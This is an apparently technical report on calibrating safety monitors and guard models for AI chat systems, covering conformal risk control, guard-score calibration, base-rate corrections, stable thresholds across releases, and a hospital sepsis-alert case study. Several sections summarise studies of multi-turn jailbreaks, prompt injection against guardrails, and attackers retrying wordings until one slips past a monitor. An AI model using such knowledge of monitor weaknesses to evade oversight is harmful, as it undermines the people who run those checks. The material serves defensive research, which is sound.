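An operator who wants more assurance about the one threshold in use can choose a confidence level, 1 − δ. For each candidate λ, the operator calculates an upper bound U(λ, n, δ) that the true risk stays below with probability at least 1 − δ. The chosen threshold is the largest λ for which U(λ, n, δ) ≤ ε, and it satisfies

P(R(λ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set.

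With 1,000 safe conversations, ε = 1% and δ = 10%, the exact Clopper-Pearson bound for counts allows five false alarms instead of nine. If the true false-alarm rate were 1%, about 7% of samples would have five or fewer false alarms, but 13% would have six or fewer, which is more than δ. Schirmer and colleagues use a slightly looser bound. They suggest this rule where a single violation would have serious consequences and there are enough examples.

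The next table gives the smallest calibration set that can support each target, if the monitor makes no errors on it.

| Tolerated error rate | Conformal risk control | Upper confidence bound, δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 45 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 |

### Controlling misses instead

The same calculation can limit the miss rate, which is the share of harmful conversations whose score stays at or above λ at every step. Raising λ reduces misses, so the operator now takes the smallest λ that meets the target. Here n is the number of harmful conversations only.

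The minimum numbers in the table stay the same, but harmful examples are much harder to find. In the running example, where one output in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to label about 990,000 randomly chosen outputs to find the 99 harmful ones that a 1% target requires. Developers instead write attacks or pay people to write them, and the guarantee then covers attacks like those.

Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, control misses in this way for attacks that unfold over several turns. They had a language model carry out 13 known kinds of attack, and added attacks written by human red-teamers. Across 78 combinations of dataset, guard model and setting, the share of attacks that got through stayed within the chosen limit, apart from small deviations consistent with chance. The same was true in a test with only 15 to 60 harmful conversations for calibration. Fifteen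 conversations support only a weak guarantee, because the lowest limit they allow is 1/16, or about 6%.

A monitor that stops every conversation meets any miss-rate guarantee, so the false-alarm rate matters as much as whether the guarantee holds. Zhang and colleagues compared monitors at thresholds that stopped 5% of harmless conversations. When the monitor could read the replies, their best versions missed between 3% and 13% of the machine-written attacks, but 20% and 47% of the human-written ones in two tests. Guaranteeing at most 5% misses on the human-written attacks would therefore have required stopping far more than 5% of harmless conversations.

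### How much the monitors caught

With a single threshold, only the lowest score matters. Schirmer and colleagues compared this approach with e-valuator, a sequential test that uses the whole history of scores. At each step, e-valuator estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failed solution than in a correct one. It raises an alarm when this ratio reaches a set value, such as 20. If the ratio were exact, the chance of it reaching 20 on a correct solution would be at most 1 in 20, however long the solution ran. In practice, e-valuator estimates the ratio with classifiers fitted to calibration data, one for each step. A second version also uses held-out examples to choose the ratio that triggers an alarm.

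On the mathematics problems, both threshold rules kept false alarms within the tolerance. The basic version of e-valuator exceeded tolerances of 5% and 10% on the weaker language model's solutions, perhaps because only 26% of them were correct, leaving few correct examples to learn from. The second version stayed within the tolerance and had about the same power, or recall, as the upper-confidence-bound rule. Conformal risk control had somewhat more power than that rule because it is less cautious.

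The larger difference was in delay. The threshold monitors raised their correct alarms about halfway through a solution on average, while the sequential tests raised theirs much later. If a monitor is used to stop harmful text, an earlier alarm means the user sees less of it.

The harmful conversations came from two datasets. In Anthropic's red-teaming data, people try over several turns to get harmful answers from a language model, and a rating records whether they succeeded. The score at each turn was Llama Guard's probability for the label "safe", given the conversation so far. False alarms stayed within the tolerance, but power levelled off below 0.8, so more than one successful attack in five went undetected. On FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, power came close to 1. The score there came from a model already trained on other FineHarm examples to detect harm word by word.

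The calibration rules were the same in both tests, so the gap comes from the scores and the data. The FineHarm result probably overstates what an operator could expect on unfamiliar traffic, because the scoring model was trained on that dataset.

Coarse scores can also increase the recall lost to a guarantee. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) asked language models for the probability that an email was phishing or spam and aimed to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different probabilities. A threshold chosen the usual way, on a validation set, flagged 4% of legitimate test emails. A conformal threshold, calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails, flagged 0.8%, but recall fell from 94% to 88%.

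Sampling error cannot explain the 4%, because at a 1% rate it would be about a quarter of a percentage point for the 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation set. Tied scores are a more likely cause. When many emails share the score at the threshold, they all pass or all get flagged, and the conformal rule counts ties against the threshold.

For GPT-4o, which used ten score values, the conformal threshold flagged only 0.1% of legitimate emails, and recall fell from 89% to 56%. The next lower value would have flagged 1.5%, above the target. Averaging three randomised answers per email gave a finer scale and raised recall to 73%, with 0.5% of legitimate emails flagged.

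### Exchangeability

Both rules assume that a new conversation is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Formally, they assume exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration conversations and the new one together would not change their joint probability distribution. Conversations drawn at random from traffic are exchangeable if the traffic's distribution doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues point out that the turns within a conversation don't have to be exchangeable. An attacker can change tactics from one turn to the next, as long as the attackers in the calibration set had the same freedom.

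These guarantees still hold if only the base rate changes, but a guarantee on precision may not. *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, an example in the software library MAPIE, sets thresholds to keep the precision of flags above 80%. The scores are simulated, and half the answers are bad. The thresholds reach a precision of 87% on the test data, but if one answer in 10,000 were bad, the same thresholds would have a precision below 0.1%.

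Other kinds of drift do weaken the guarantees. If the total variation distance between the new conversations and the calibration set is d, the error rate can rise from ε to as much as ε + d. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Suppose 2% of safe conversations are now in a language that the calibration set lacked, and the rest are unchanged. The distance is then at most 2%, so a 1% guarantee becomes a 3% guarantee. The bound is of limited use in practice because operators rarely know d, and even a small d can be much larger than a target of 0.1%.

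Tests with deliberate shifts gave mixed results:

- Bista and colleagues calibrated an email classifier on one source of legitimate mail and tested it on another. It flagged 2.1% instead of at most 1%. Of the four other combinations of source and model with reported results, three stayed within the target and one flagged 1.7%.
- Zhang and colleagues calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, and the miss guarantee still held in most cases but not all.
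- In *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), a study of question answering, conformal risk control broke a 5% target in all ten runs under two unfavourable orderings of school mathematics questions.

An attacker who tries many wordings and keeps the one that passes deliberately breaks exchangeability, because the resulting harmful conversation is not a random draw from the same source as the calibration set. A larger calibration set doesn't help if the attacker can react to the threshold.

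Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, measured this for guardrails in which a general-purpose language model answers only "block" or "allow". Such a guardrail has no threshold to move, so they varied its instructions, looking for a version whose upper bound on the miss rate met the target. Trying 20 versions on the same data makes a bad one more likely to pass by luck, so their simpler method divided the permitted failure probability by 20.

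The tests of the guardrails used prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that an AI system will read. In all 20 cases where a version passed, its miss rate on fresh data was within the target of 10, 20 or 30%. In four more cases, the simpler method found no version that passed.

Jawad and colleagues then let the attacker make up to 100 attempts per example, which their guarantee does not cover. Instructions from an ordinary optimiser eventually let through 80% of the attacks, while those certified for a 10% miss rate let through at most 7%. But the certified instructions were so strict that they allowed only 58% of harmless inputs in the ordinary test, which few services would accept.

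### Averages and recalibration

Even under exchangeability, a guarantee on an average can hide a failure in a small group. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, studied AI agents that send emails or make payments by filling in fields such as the recipient and the message. Text from a malicious web page may reasonably influence the message but should never change the recipient. When a 10% limit applied across all fields, only 2.9% of fields in one test broke the rule, but these included every recipient or account field under attack.

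Rahman and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each type of field, but this again left too few examples. Fields containing passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set. With 22 examples, the lowest target that can be guaranteed is 1/23, or 4.3%, so a 1% guarantee was impossible. The researchers pooled these fields with other high-risk ones, but the guarantee then covers only the pool as a whole.

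An operator who notices a shift can collect new labels and calibrate again, reweight the old examples to resemble the new traffic, or use an audit sample to bound the current error rate. Recalibration restores the guarantee but not the quality of the score. When Rahman and colleagues removed the attackers' exact words from the text that their detector compared with each field, the detector ranked fields worse than chance. Under a comparison threshold set before the change, attackers altered 4.8% of all recipient and account fields on average, and 60% in the worst case, although the limit was 2%. Recalibrating the researchers' own method on the new attacks cut the rate to 0.04%, but the method then blocked or altered 84% of harmless fields.

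### Calibrating on a stand-in for future shifts

Recalibration happens after a shift. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether calibrating in advance on a different kind of data would help. Its October 2026 experiments used decision models, which are language models that choose from a list of options, for example to route a customer's message. The model answers if a risk score is below a threshold and otherwise abstains. A high score means the answer is likely wrong. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among answered inputs.

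The researchers certified thresholds on two calibration sets. One held ordinary data from four tasks that the models had trained on, including news classification and science questions. The other held data from two unfamiliar tasks, as a proxy for future shifts. They split each set in half, used the first half to fit the risk score and propose thresholds, and then tested those thresholds on the second half, from strictest to most permissive. A threshold passed if the 90% upper confidence bound on its error rate was below the target. They stopped testing at the first failure and certified the last threshold that had passed.

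The tests covered nine shifted environments that were in neither set, such as banking queries with 77 possible categories, news topics in changed proportions, and reworded options. Each of the two models had three training runs, which gave 27 tests per model. A violation is a test in which the error rate among answered inputs exceeded 10%.

| Threshold certified on | Smaller model: violations | Smaller model: inputs answered | Larger model: violations | Larger model: inputs answered |
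|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 4 of 27 | 33.3% | 6 of 27 | 60.4% |
| Both sets pooled | 8 of 27 | 39.1% | 3 of 27 | 55.9% |
| Each set separately, stricter one used | 3 of 27 | 32.8% | 2 of 27 | 52.7% |

The stricter of the two thresholds gave the fewest violations for both models. This is partly automatic, because a stricter threshold leaves fewer chances for error, and some of the differences amount to a single test. The evidence against pooling is stronger for the smaller model. When the sets are pooled, easy examples from one can offset errors in the other. Across the 5, 10 and 20% targets combined, the stricter threshold had 7 violations for the smaller model and 4 for the larger, compared with 22 and 12 for pooling.

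Saeed and colleagues found this rule after the fact, while analysing their results, and they say it needs confirmation. The three runs also share test items, so the 27 tests are not independent. At the 5% target, certification on ordinary data failed in five of six runs. In those five, the model abstained on everything, so it produced no violations but also no answers. The 400 examples in the second half were too few to certify a 5% error rate unless the answers were almost perfect.

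A stricter threshold does not always make the remaining answers safer either. In a separate test, the system switched to the stricter threshold after a drift alarm. On one set of customer requests, half of which fitted none of the listed categories, the smaller model then answered 5% of inputs instead of 14%, but the share of streams that broke the 10% target rose from 20% to 38%. The error rate among answered inputs can rise when a threshold removes more right answers than wrong ones. Flagging more inputs cannot raise a safety monitor's miss rate in this way, but it will raise the false alarm rate. If an operator calibrated a guard model on both familiar and unfamiliar attacks and used whichever threshold flagged more, the extra caution would therefore lead to more refusals.

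## Open guard models: what their scores mean on new data and after updates

Risk control uses a guard model's score only to rank items, and sets the threshold from labelled examples. An operator who has just downloaded an open guard model, which anyone can run on their own machines, may not have labelled examples yet. The model's score is between 0 and 1 and looks like a probability of harm, so 0.5 looks like the natural threshold.

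### How a guard model produces a score

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, had Meta staff label 13,997 prompts and replies, and trained a language model on three-quarters of them. The model receives a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and its first token is either "safe" or "unsafe". Before a language model writes a token, it gives every candidate a number called a logit, which is higher for likelier tokens. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, keep only the logits z of the two labels and rescale them into probabilities that add up to one:

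p(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe)) = σ(z_unsafe − z_safe).

The function σ is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the logit for "unsafe" exceeds the logit for "safe" by 2.2, the score is 0.90, and if it exceeds it by 4.6, the score is 0.99. The two logits are equal at a score of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the same verdict the guard would write.

In Llama Guard's labelled data, 48% of the prompts and 53% of the replies were unsafe, far more than in ordinary use, so we can't assume that half of the items scored 0.5 in real traffic are harmful. Setting the threshold at 0.5 also means treating a false flag as equally bad as a miss.

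*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guards at a threshold of 0.5 because operators often don't know the share of harmful items in their data, which they would need to tune the threshold. On ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a chatbot, Qwen3Guard had a larger area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes performance across all thresholds, than NemoGuard (0.90 against 0.82). But at 0.5, Qwen3Guard had a lower F1 score, an average of precision and recall (0.69 against 0.77), so 0.5 was probably a poor threshold for it on this dataset.

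The score also depends on things other than harm. *Guarding the Meaning* reports that guard scores, including Llama Guard 3's, vary between paraphrases of the same text, so wording alone can move an item across the threshold. Some newer guards write out their reasoning before the verdict, and the verdict can change from one run to the next. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that when one of these guards reasoned again about the same items, 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% of its verdicts on images changed.

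### Calibration in 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks of prompts and replies. They measured expected calibration error, which compares a guard's confidence in its verdicts, safe or unsafe, with the share of verdicts that were right. They regard an error above 10% as poor. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, at 11.4%. On prompts, the first Llama Guard averaged 28.5% and Llama Guard 3 averaged 16.1%.

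Six of the nine guards were overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, for example, gave most of their verdicts with 90 to 100% confidence but were right less often than that. The other three, MD-Judge and two guards from the Aegis family, were not overconfident.

The share of harmful items in the benchmarks ranges from 13% in ToxicChat to 100% in HarmBench, far higher than in real traffic. When every item is harmful, calibration error mostly measures the gap between confidence and recall. Llama Guard's 68% error on HarmBench therefore means that it confidently classified most of the harmful requests as safe. These figures don't measure calibration at a base rate of one in ten thousand.

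Jailbreaks made the scores less reliable, especially on prompts. For the six guards that judge both prompts and replies, error on a set of jailbreak attacks averaged 51% for prompts and 20% for replies. Liu and colleagues suspect that attacks change the prompt more than they change the reply.

Llama Guard's calibration error also varied with the model that wrote the reply. It was 10.5% for Llama 2 and 49.4% for a model called Solar. Llama Guard's developers had trained it on replies from Meta's own models. Part of this spread is noise, because each of the ten models supplied only 33 to 69 replies and small samples inflate calibration error. Still, the guard's scores may not keep their meaning when an operator replaces the chatbot.

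A guard model's score for a reply may partly reflect the prompt, so the guard may flag a chatbot for refusing a dangerous request. When Liu and colleagues replaced replies with a single space, which cannot be harmful, Llama Guard 3's average probability of "safe" was 63% for safe prompts and 16% for unsafe ones. Lek and colleagues found the same effect with real replies. Pairing safe replies with unsafe rather than safe prompts raised the share of "unsafe" verdicts by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 21 for Llama Guard 3.

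### What three corrections change

Liu and colleagues then tried three corrections that apply simple arithmetic to the lead, L = z_unsafe − z_safe, and leave the guard unchanged.

Temperature scaling divides L by a number T, which the operator fits to labelled examples. With T = 2, a lead of 4.6 becomes 2.3 and the score falls from 0.99 to 0.91. Dividing every lead by the same positive number keeps the items in the same order, so the ROC curve does not change. Positive leads also stay positive, so verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. An operator who uses another threshold and adjusts it to match the new scores will flag the same items as before.

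Contextual calibration needs no labeled data. The operator gives the guard an input without content, such as a space, and measures the "unsafe" label's lead over the "safe" label. This lead is assumed to reflect the guard's bias, so the operator subtracts it from the lead for every other prompt. The correction keeps the ranking of prompts but can change verdicts. Llama Guard 3 gave a blank prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe, so after the correction every prompt whose original unsafe probability was above 0.095 counts as unsafe. WildGuard gave the blank prompt 99.5%, so its new threshold is 0.005.

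Batch calibration estimates the guard's bias from its average probabilities on a batch of unlabelled items. It works badly when one label dominates the batch, because it treats a real majority as bias. On HarmBench, it raised Llama Guard 3's error from 8.8% to 23.3%. Ordinary traffic would cause the opposite mistake. For example, an average score of 0.01 would lower the threshold to 0.01.

The table averages calibration error over the guards, using the per-guard figures that Liu and colleagues report.

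| Correction | Prompts (6 guards) | Replies (9 guards) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 21.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 20.5% | 19.8% |
| Contextual calibration | 21.5% | 26.4% |
| Batch calibration | 25.7% | 21.4% |

On prompts, contextual calibration reduced error for five of the six guards by at most 2.9 percentage points and raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%, though Liu and colleagues call it impressively effective. The low dividing line probably explains WildGuard's increase, since its error nearly vanished on the two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts and rose on most of the others. Temperature scaling was the safest choice, though its gains were small. *UniGuard* (2026) still uses both methods as baselines for newer guards.

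### Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026) reports much larger gains from temperature scaling. The benchmark takes about 200 items from each of seven safety datasets, with half the items harmful, and gives every model the same items. Hu tested six open general-purpose language models, now about two years old, and four guards. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Fitted temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0 cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

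The models differ from those in the 2024 study, but so does the data used to fit the temperature. Hu fitted it on half of the pooled items and measured the error on the other half. Liu and colleagues fitted it on one benchmark of 450 prompts and applied it to all the others. A temperature seems to work well on data similar to what it was fitted on, but an operator with new traffic doesn't have the labels needed to fit one to that traffic.

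Calibration was also a poor indicator of which mistakes a model made. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models Hu ranked, but it missed 54% of harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless ones. On average, the guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but two of the guards missed far more of the harmful items.

| Model | False positive rate | Miss rate | Calibration error |
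|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |

WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because each model's training data overlaps with one of the benchmarks. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses are harms it was not built to catch.

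All these rates come from the default verdicts, which can be a bad choice when harm is rare. Suppose the rates held in the running example, where 100 outputs in a million are harmful, and a miss counts as 1,000 units and a false flag as one. Llama Guard 3's errors would total about 82,500 units a day and WildGuard's about 141,900, compared with 100,000 for a monitor that never flagged anything. The real false positive rates would probably be lower, since some of the benchmark's harmless items were designed to resemble harmful ones. But WildGuard's threshold would still need checking before use, even though the model has the lowest miss rate in the table.

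For general-purpose models, the score also depends on the instructions. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" cut Llama-3.1-8B's false positive rate on one dataset from 97% to 33%. An operator who edits the instructions therefore has to set the threshold again. Some newer models provide no such score. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini does not expose its token probabilities, so Hu could record only the 1-to-10 confidence rating in its output.

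### Correcting for a new base rate

Even a perfectly calibrated guard needs a correction when harm becomes rarer or more common. The derivation is short if one works with odds, p / (1 − p), instead of probabilities. By Bayes' rule,

odds of harm given the item = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio says how many times more common such an item is among harmful items than among harmless ones. If only the base rate changes, from π_old to π_new, the likelihood ratio stays the same, so

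new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)].

If a guard calibrated where 1% of items are harmful gives an item a score of 0.5, the odds of harm are 1 at that base rate. At a base rate of 0.01%, the prior odds drop from 1/99 to 1/9,999. The odds of harm drop by the same factor, to 99/9,999 or about 0.0099, which is a probability of just under 1%. The next table gives the probability of harm at a base rate of 0.01% for this guard and for one calibrated on a mix like Llama Guard's training prompts.

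| Score | Calibrated at 1% harmful | Calibrated at 48% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 49% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 10% |

For the guard in the last column, a score of 0.5 is almost no evidence of harm. The earlier rule of flagging anything with a probability above 1/1,001 corresponds to a score threshold of about 0.90. The correction multiplies every item's odds by the same number, so, like the other corrections, it keeps the items in the same order.

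High scores matter most here, and overconfidence causes the largest errors in them. If the right temperature for the guard in the last column is 5, a raw score of 0.999 becomes 0.80. After the base-rate correction, the probability of harm is then about 0.04%, compared with 10% without temperature scaling. The formula also needs an estimate of the new base rate, and it fails if harmful items look different from before, as they do when attackers adapt.

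### A self-harm detector on chatbot text

In practice, the base rate and the text often change together. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe a detector built at IBM to find text about self-harm. They trained it on Reddit posts, half from a forum about suicide and half from a forum for teenagers, and applied it to 20,000 items from logs of conversations with language models.

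| Detector | Test data | Precision | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Reddit posts | 98.1% | 4.0% | 1.77% |
| Original | Reddit posts, rewritten by a model | 97.3% | 30.2% | 1.87% |
| Original | Conversation logs | 30.2% | 64.0% | 0.37% |
| Retrained, three classes | Conversation logs | 82.2% | 6.7% | 0.09% |
| Retrained, two classes | Conversation logs | 75.2% | 4.5% | 0.14% |

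Zhang and Ren say that false refusals made such guardrails almost unusable. The percentages imply that 89 of the 20,000 log items were harmful and that the detector flagged 106 items, 74 of them wrongly. Precision fell sharply, even though the false positive rate was lower than on Reddit, because harmful items made up only 0.45% of the log, compared with about half of the Reddit data. At the Reddit error rates, that difference would have cut precision to about 20%. The misses are more worrying, since the detector caught only 32 of the 89 harmful items.

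The first of five experiments was this test of the original detector on new data, which also included 6,000 user-submitted examples. In the second, a language model paraphrased the Reddit test posts, keeping the subjects and the base rate the same. The miss rate rose from 4% to 30%, so the style of machine-written text seems to affect the detector by itself. The third experiment automatically measured the similarity between each post and its paraphrase, and over 98% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Zhang and Ren take this as proof that the meaning had not changed, which is too strong. One of their own examples lost its sentences about loneliness, so some of the extra misses may come from missing content.

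The last two experiments tested remedies. Zhang and Ren ran the original detector on the logs, had people check what it flagged, and collected the false alarms. In the fourth experiment, they retrained the detector with these false alarms as a third, "neutral" class. In the fifth, they replaced the teenagers' posts with the false alarms and kept two classes. Both helped greatly. The three-class version caught 83 of the 89 harmful items with 18 false alarms, and the two-class version caught 85 with 28, so the choice between them matters much less than adding the new data.

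The drop in false alarms makes sense because the detectors were trained on false alarms, but it is less clear why misses also fell, since the added examples were all harmless. These examples came from the same logs as the test items, so the detectors might do worse on another chatbot. The test set also includes only items on which all five annotators agreed, which excludes the hardest cases.

### Keeping a threshold's meaning across releases

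Retraining fixed the IBM detector's errors, but a retrained monitor has a new score scale. Fine-tuning a guard or compressing it to run faster can also change the scale. Suppose a new version ranks every item exactly as the old one did but doubles every lead L. If the threshold stays at 0.9, the new version flags everything that scored above 0.75 on the old one. The monitor separates harmful from harmless items as well as before, but users see more refusals.

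Cisco, which sells software that detects attacks on AI systems, gives the example of a customer who chose a setting that flags about one harmless request in 1,000. After an update, the same setting might flag one in 200 or one in 20,000 without anyone noticing. In the running example, false flags would go from 1,000 a day to about 5,000 or 50.

To address this, before releasing each version, the company converts its raw scores into calibrated scores that correspond to fixed false positive rates. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) starts by scoring a large set of harmless items with the new version and sorting the results. The raw score that only one harmless item in 1,000 exceeds becomes a calibrated score of 0.5, the score that one in 100 exceeds becomes 0.3, and so on, with scores between these points interpolated. If the raw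 score for one in 1,000 is 0.90 in the old version and 0.97 in the new one, both become 0.5. The conversion ships with the model, so customers can keep their thresholds.

A calibrated score of 0.5 then means that one in 1,000 harmless items scores at least that high, not that the item has a 50% chance of being harmful. Berlin chose this definition because it requires no harmful examples and does not depend on the base rate or on the attackers, who change more quickly than ordinary users do.

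It does need many harmless ones. To estimate a false positive rate p to within a relative error r, with 95% confidence, takes about

n ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

items. For a rate of 0.1%, 16,000 harmless items give a margin of plus or minus 50%, and 64,000 give 25%. A rate of 0.01% takes ten times as many.

Berlin tested the method on credit card fraud, using 59,706 legitimate transactions to build the translation and 139,315 others to check it.

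| Calibrated score | Intended false positive rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 10.05% |
| 0.30 | 1% | 1.02% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.1005% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.0093% |

The agreement at the strict end is partly luck. The translation at 0.1% rests on about 60 transactions, so an error of 20% would not have been surprising. At 0.01%, the check produced 13 false alarms, which fits any true rate from 0.005% to 0.016%. The test also used only one version of a simple fraud detector on one dataset, with no guard model, retrained version or change in customers' behaviour.

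Guard models may be harder to calibrate in this way if many of their scores are tied, as they were in the tests on phishing emails. Berlin avoided one common type of classifier because its scores bunched together at a false positive rate of about 0.1%. An overconfident guard's scores may also bunch together if the software rounds them to 0 or 1. Storing the lead L instead of the rounded probability should help.

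The harmless set also has to be free of harmful outputs. Using all traffic instead works tolerably for a target of 0.1%, because about 1,000 outputs in a million lie above the threshold and, in the running example, only 100 in a million are harmful. For a target of 0.01%, only 100 outputs lie above the threshold, and most of them could be harmful. The threshold would then be too high, and the monitor would miss more harmful outputs than it should.

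As with a refusal budget, a worse version could keep the same calibrated thresholds and miss more attacks. Berlin therefore recommends a separate comparison of how much each version catches at the same false positive rate. The fraud detector caught 83% of fraud at a 0.1% false positive rate.

The translation also goes out of date when harmless traffic changes, just as Anthropic's thresholds produced different refusal rates on WildChat and on live conversations. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which sets thresholds for image classifiers from harmless examples, requires new examples whenever the classifier, its input processing or the user population changes. A developer knows when the first two change, but a change in users is harder to notice. Drift alarms are meant to detect it from the scores alone.

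## The Epic sepsis alert: a vendor's threshold in hospitals

Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, gave hospitals a suggested range for the threshold of its sepsis alert, and the hospitals had to find out for themselves how it worked on their patients. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic's software serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Hospitals record what happens to all their patients, including those who never trigger an alert, so independent researchers could count missed cases as well as false alarms.

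### What the score predicts and what an alert asks for

Epic released the first version of its sepsis alert in 2018. It combines facts from a patient's record, such as laboratory results and medications, into a score from 0 to 100, and recalculates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Karandeep Singh, who led the University of Michigan's committee on clinical AI, described the score to Piatek as the percent chance of developing sepsis within six hours (*Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*).

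*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and that a committee at Michigan's hospital chose 6. If the score were the percentage chance of sepsis, the cost rule would make 6 the right threshold for a hospital that considers a missed case about 16 times as bad as a false alarm.

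*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes the alert at two emergency departments in Houston, which also used a threshold of 6. When a doctor or nurse opened a flagged patient's chart, they were interrupted by a pop-up meant to make them consider treating the patient for sepsis. A false alarm takes up their time and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

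### The 2021 test at Michigan

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They studied over 38,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, meaning a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 50%, and Epic had reported 76 to 83%.

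At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays and caught 33% of the sepsis cases, with a precision of 12%. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught 18% of cases with a precision of about 7%.

Doctors had already begun treating many of the patients the model caught. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 hospital stays the model flagged. The model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, but doctors still gave timely antibiotics in 60% of them.

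Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from their different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss cases. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he added that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition he considered less useful to hospitals and patients.

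Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* also quotes the company's argument that the model would likely have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Epic is right that the best threshold depends on who has to respond. But the researchers' threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. It missed two-thirds of the cases, and a higher threshold would have missed more.

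Epic also cited a study from South Carolina that linked its system to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found only one study suggesting that Epic's model improved patient outcomes. That study compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced the alert, so better detection of mild cases could have lowered the death rate without preventing any deaths.

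Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools tests covering 922,754 patients or stays and reports an average area under the curve of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

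### Spring 2020

Michigan's hospital switched the alert off in April 2020 because nurses reported far too many alerts, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts in four health systems at a threshold of 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and two weeks later it was 23%.

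The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. This raises the share of patients with an alert but cannot raise the number of alerts. Even if none of the missing patients had triggered alerts, the original 953 alerts would have come from only 14% of the remaining patients. The rest of the increase in that share must have come from new, sicker patients or from higher scores among the others.

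The following example shows how a change in patients can produce numbers like these without any change in the model. The groups and their alert rates are invented.

| Patients | Alert rate | Number before | Alerts before | Number after | Alerts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned surgery | 2% | 4,000 | 80 | 500 | 10 |
| Other illnesses | 14.5% | 6,000 | 870 | 4,500 | about 650 |
| COVID-19 | 45% | 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 720 |
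| Total | | 10,000 | 950 | 6,600 | about 1,380 |

Each group's alert rate stays the same, but the overall rate rises from 9.5% to 21%. The false positive rate can rise in the same way, because it is an average over different kinds of patients without sepsis. A refusal budget that limited alerts to 9% of patients would have required a higher threshold just as the wards filled with sicker people.

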